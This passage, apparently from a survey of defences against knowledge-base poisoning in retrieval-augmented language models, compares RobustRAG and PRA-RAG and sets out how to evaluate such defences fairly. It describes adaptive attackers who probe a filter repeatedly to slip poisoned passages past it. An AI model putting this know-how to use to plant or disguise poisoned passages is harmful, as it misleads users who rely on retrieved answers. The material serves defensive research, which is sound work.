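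Without an attack, RobustRAG barely reduces accuracy on short answers. With Mistral 7B, it answered 71% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. On Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, the figures were 56% and 57%. Another version adds up the model's next-word probabilities over all the passages instead of counting keywords, and its largest loss on questions was seven points. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but reduced the share of certified questions. The loss was larger for long texts. When a language model scored biographies from 0 to 100, ordinary RAG with Mistral 7B averaged 78.4 and the keyword version averaged 64.8.

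Answers took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as with ordinary RAG. Ten separate calls don't take ten times as long because each one contains only one passage. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. A question that needs facts from two articles would be harder, since the two might never appear in the same call.

Tan and colleagues combine the passages before the model writes anything, which avoids the repeated answers. Their system, PRA-RAG, forms every possible subset of n passages from the K it has retrieved and represents each subset as a vector. It then selects the subset at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. For this to work, most subsets must contain no poisoned passage. With ε poisoned passages, the condition is

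$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

Requiring most subsets to be clean is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. If the system forms pairs from ten passages, two poisoned passages leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21. With subsets of three, even two poisoned passages are too many, because only 56 of the 120 subsets are clean.

On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG had an accuracy of 71% and an attack success rate of 1%. This result is better evidence for the system than its theorem, which bounds how far poisoned passages can move the selected vector but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The certificates of Xiang and colleagues apply to the answer itself.

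### How to test a defence

A defence can look strong because the attacker in the test knew nothing about it. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that missed only 1.5% of the published passages on Natural Questions. They then tested it against an attacker who could check up to 500 times per passage whether the filter had let it through, and who got 97.7% of the passages past it. Reporting only the 1.5% would have been very misleading, and the 97.7% is informative only if the 500 checks are reported with it. In a fair test, therefore, the attacker knows the defence and has a fixed budget for adapting to it, and the evaluator reports calls to the target, calls to surrogates and the number of planted passages separately. The evaluator should also run the undefended system with the same budgets.

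A single success rate can also make the wrong defence look better. Suppose each attempt on an undefended system has a 10% chance of success for every goal. Defence A reduces the chance to 1% for every goal. Defence B makes 60% of the goals impossible and leaves the others at 10%.

| Attempts per goal | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 40% |
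| 500 | 100% | 99% | 40% |

Defence A only forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt requires an edit to the city's website, but a very small one if the attacker can run a copy of the defence on a surrogate. Defence B keeps working however many attempts the attacker makes. An evaluator who made one attempt per goal would choose A, and one who made 50 would find no difference. Evaluators need the whole success curve, with and without the defence, to distinguish the two, and the curve is only as accurate as the judge.

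The test must also measure the harm to ordinary users. A system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero, so Tan and colleagues define the aim of a defence as the lowest ASR that keeps accuracy above a chosen minimum. For a filter, the evaluator needs the false positive rate, the share of genuine passages that it blocks, at the threshold the operator will use. Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 did not report this rate. If the city's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day from five passages each, a filter with a 5% false positive rate removes about 250 genuine passages a day even when nobody is attacking, and some of these will come from the only page with the answer.

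Some researchers instead report the AUROC, the probability that a filter gives a random poisoned passage a more suspicious score than a random genuine one. This measures how well the filter ranks passages, but not how many poisoned passages it misses once an operator chooses a threshold and blocks everything above it. In one test on medical texts, Kumar and Sahaym's filter had an AUROC of 0.953 out of 1 but missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at its chosen threshold. With the threshold reset to block 5% of the genuine passages, it missed 32%.

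The ordinary questions in such a test should include some whose true answer has recently changed. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that their experiments never required a filter to tell a poisoned passage from a legitimate correction. If the museum really did move its closing day to Tuesday, the new page would contradict several older ones, and a defence that trusts the majority would keep giving the old closing day.
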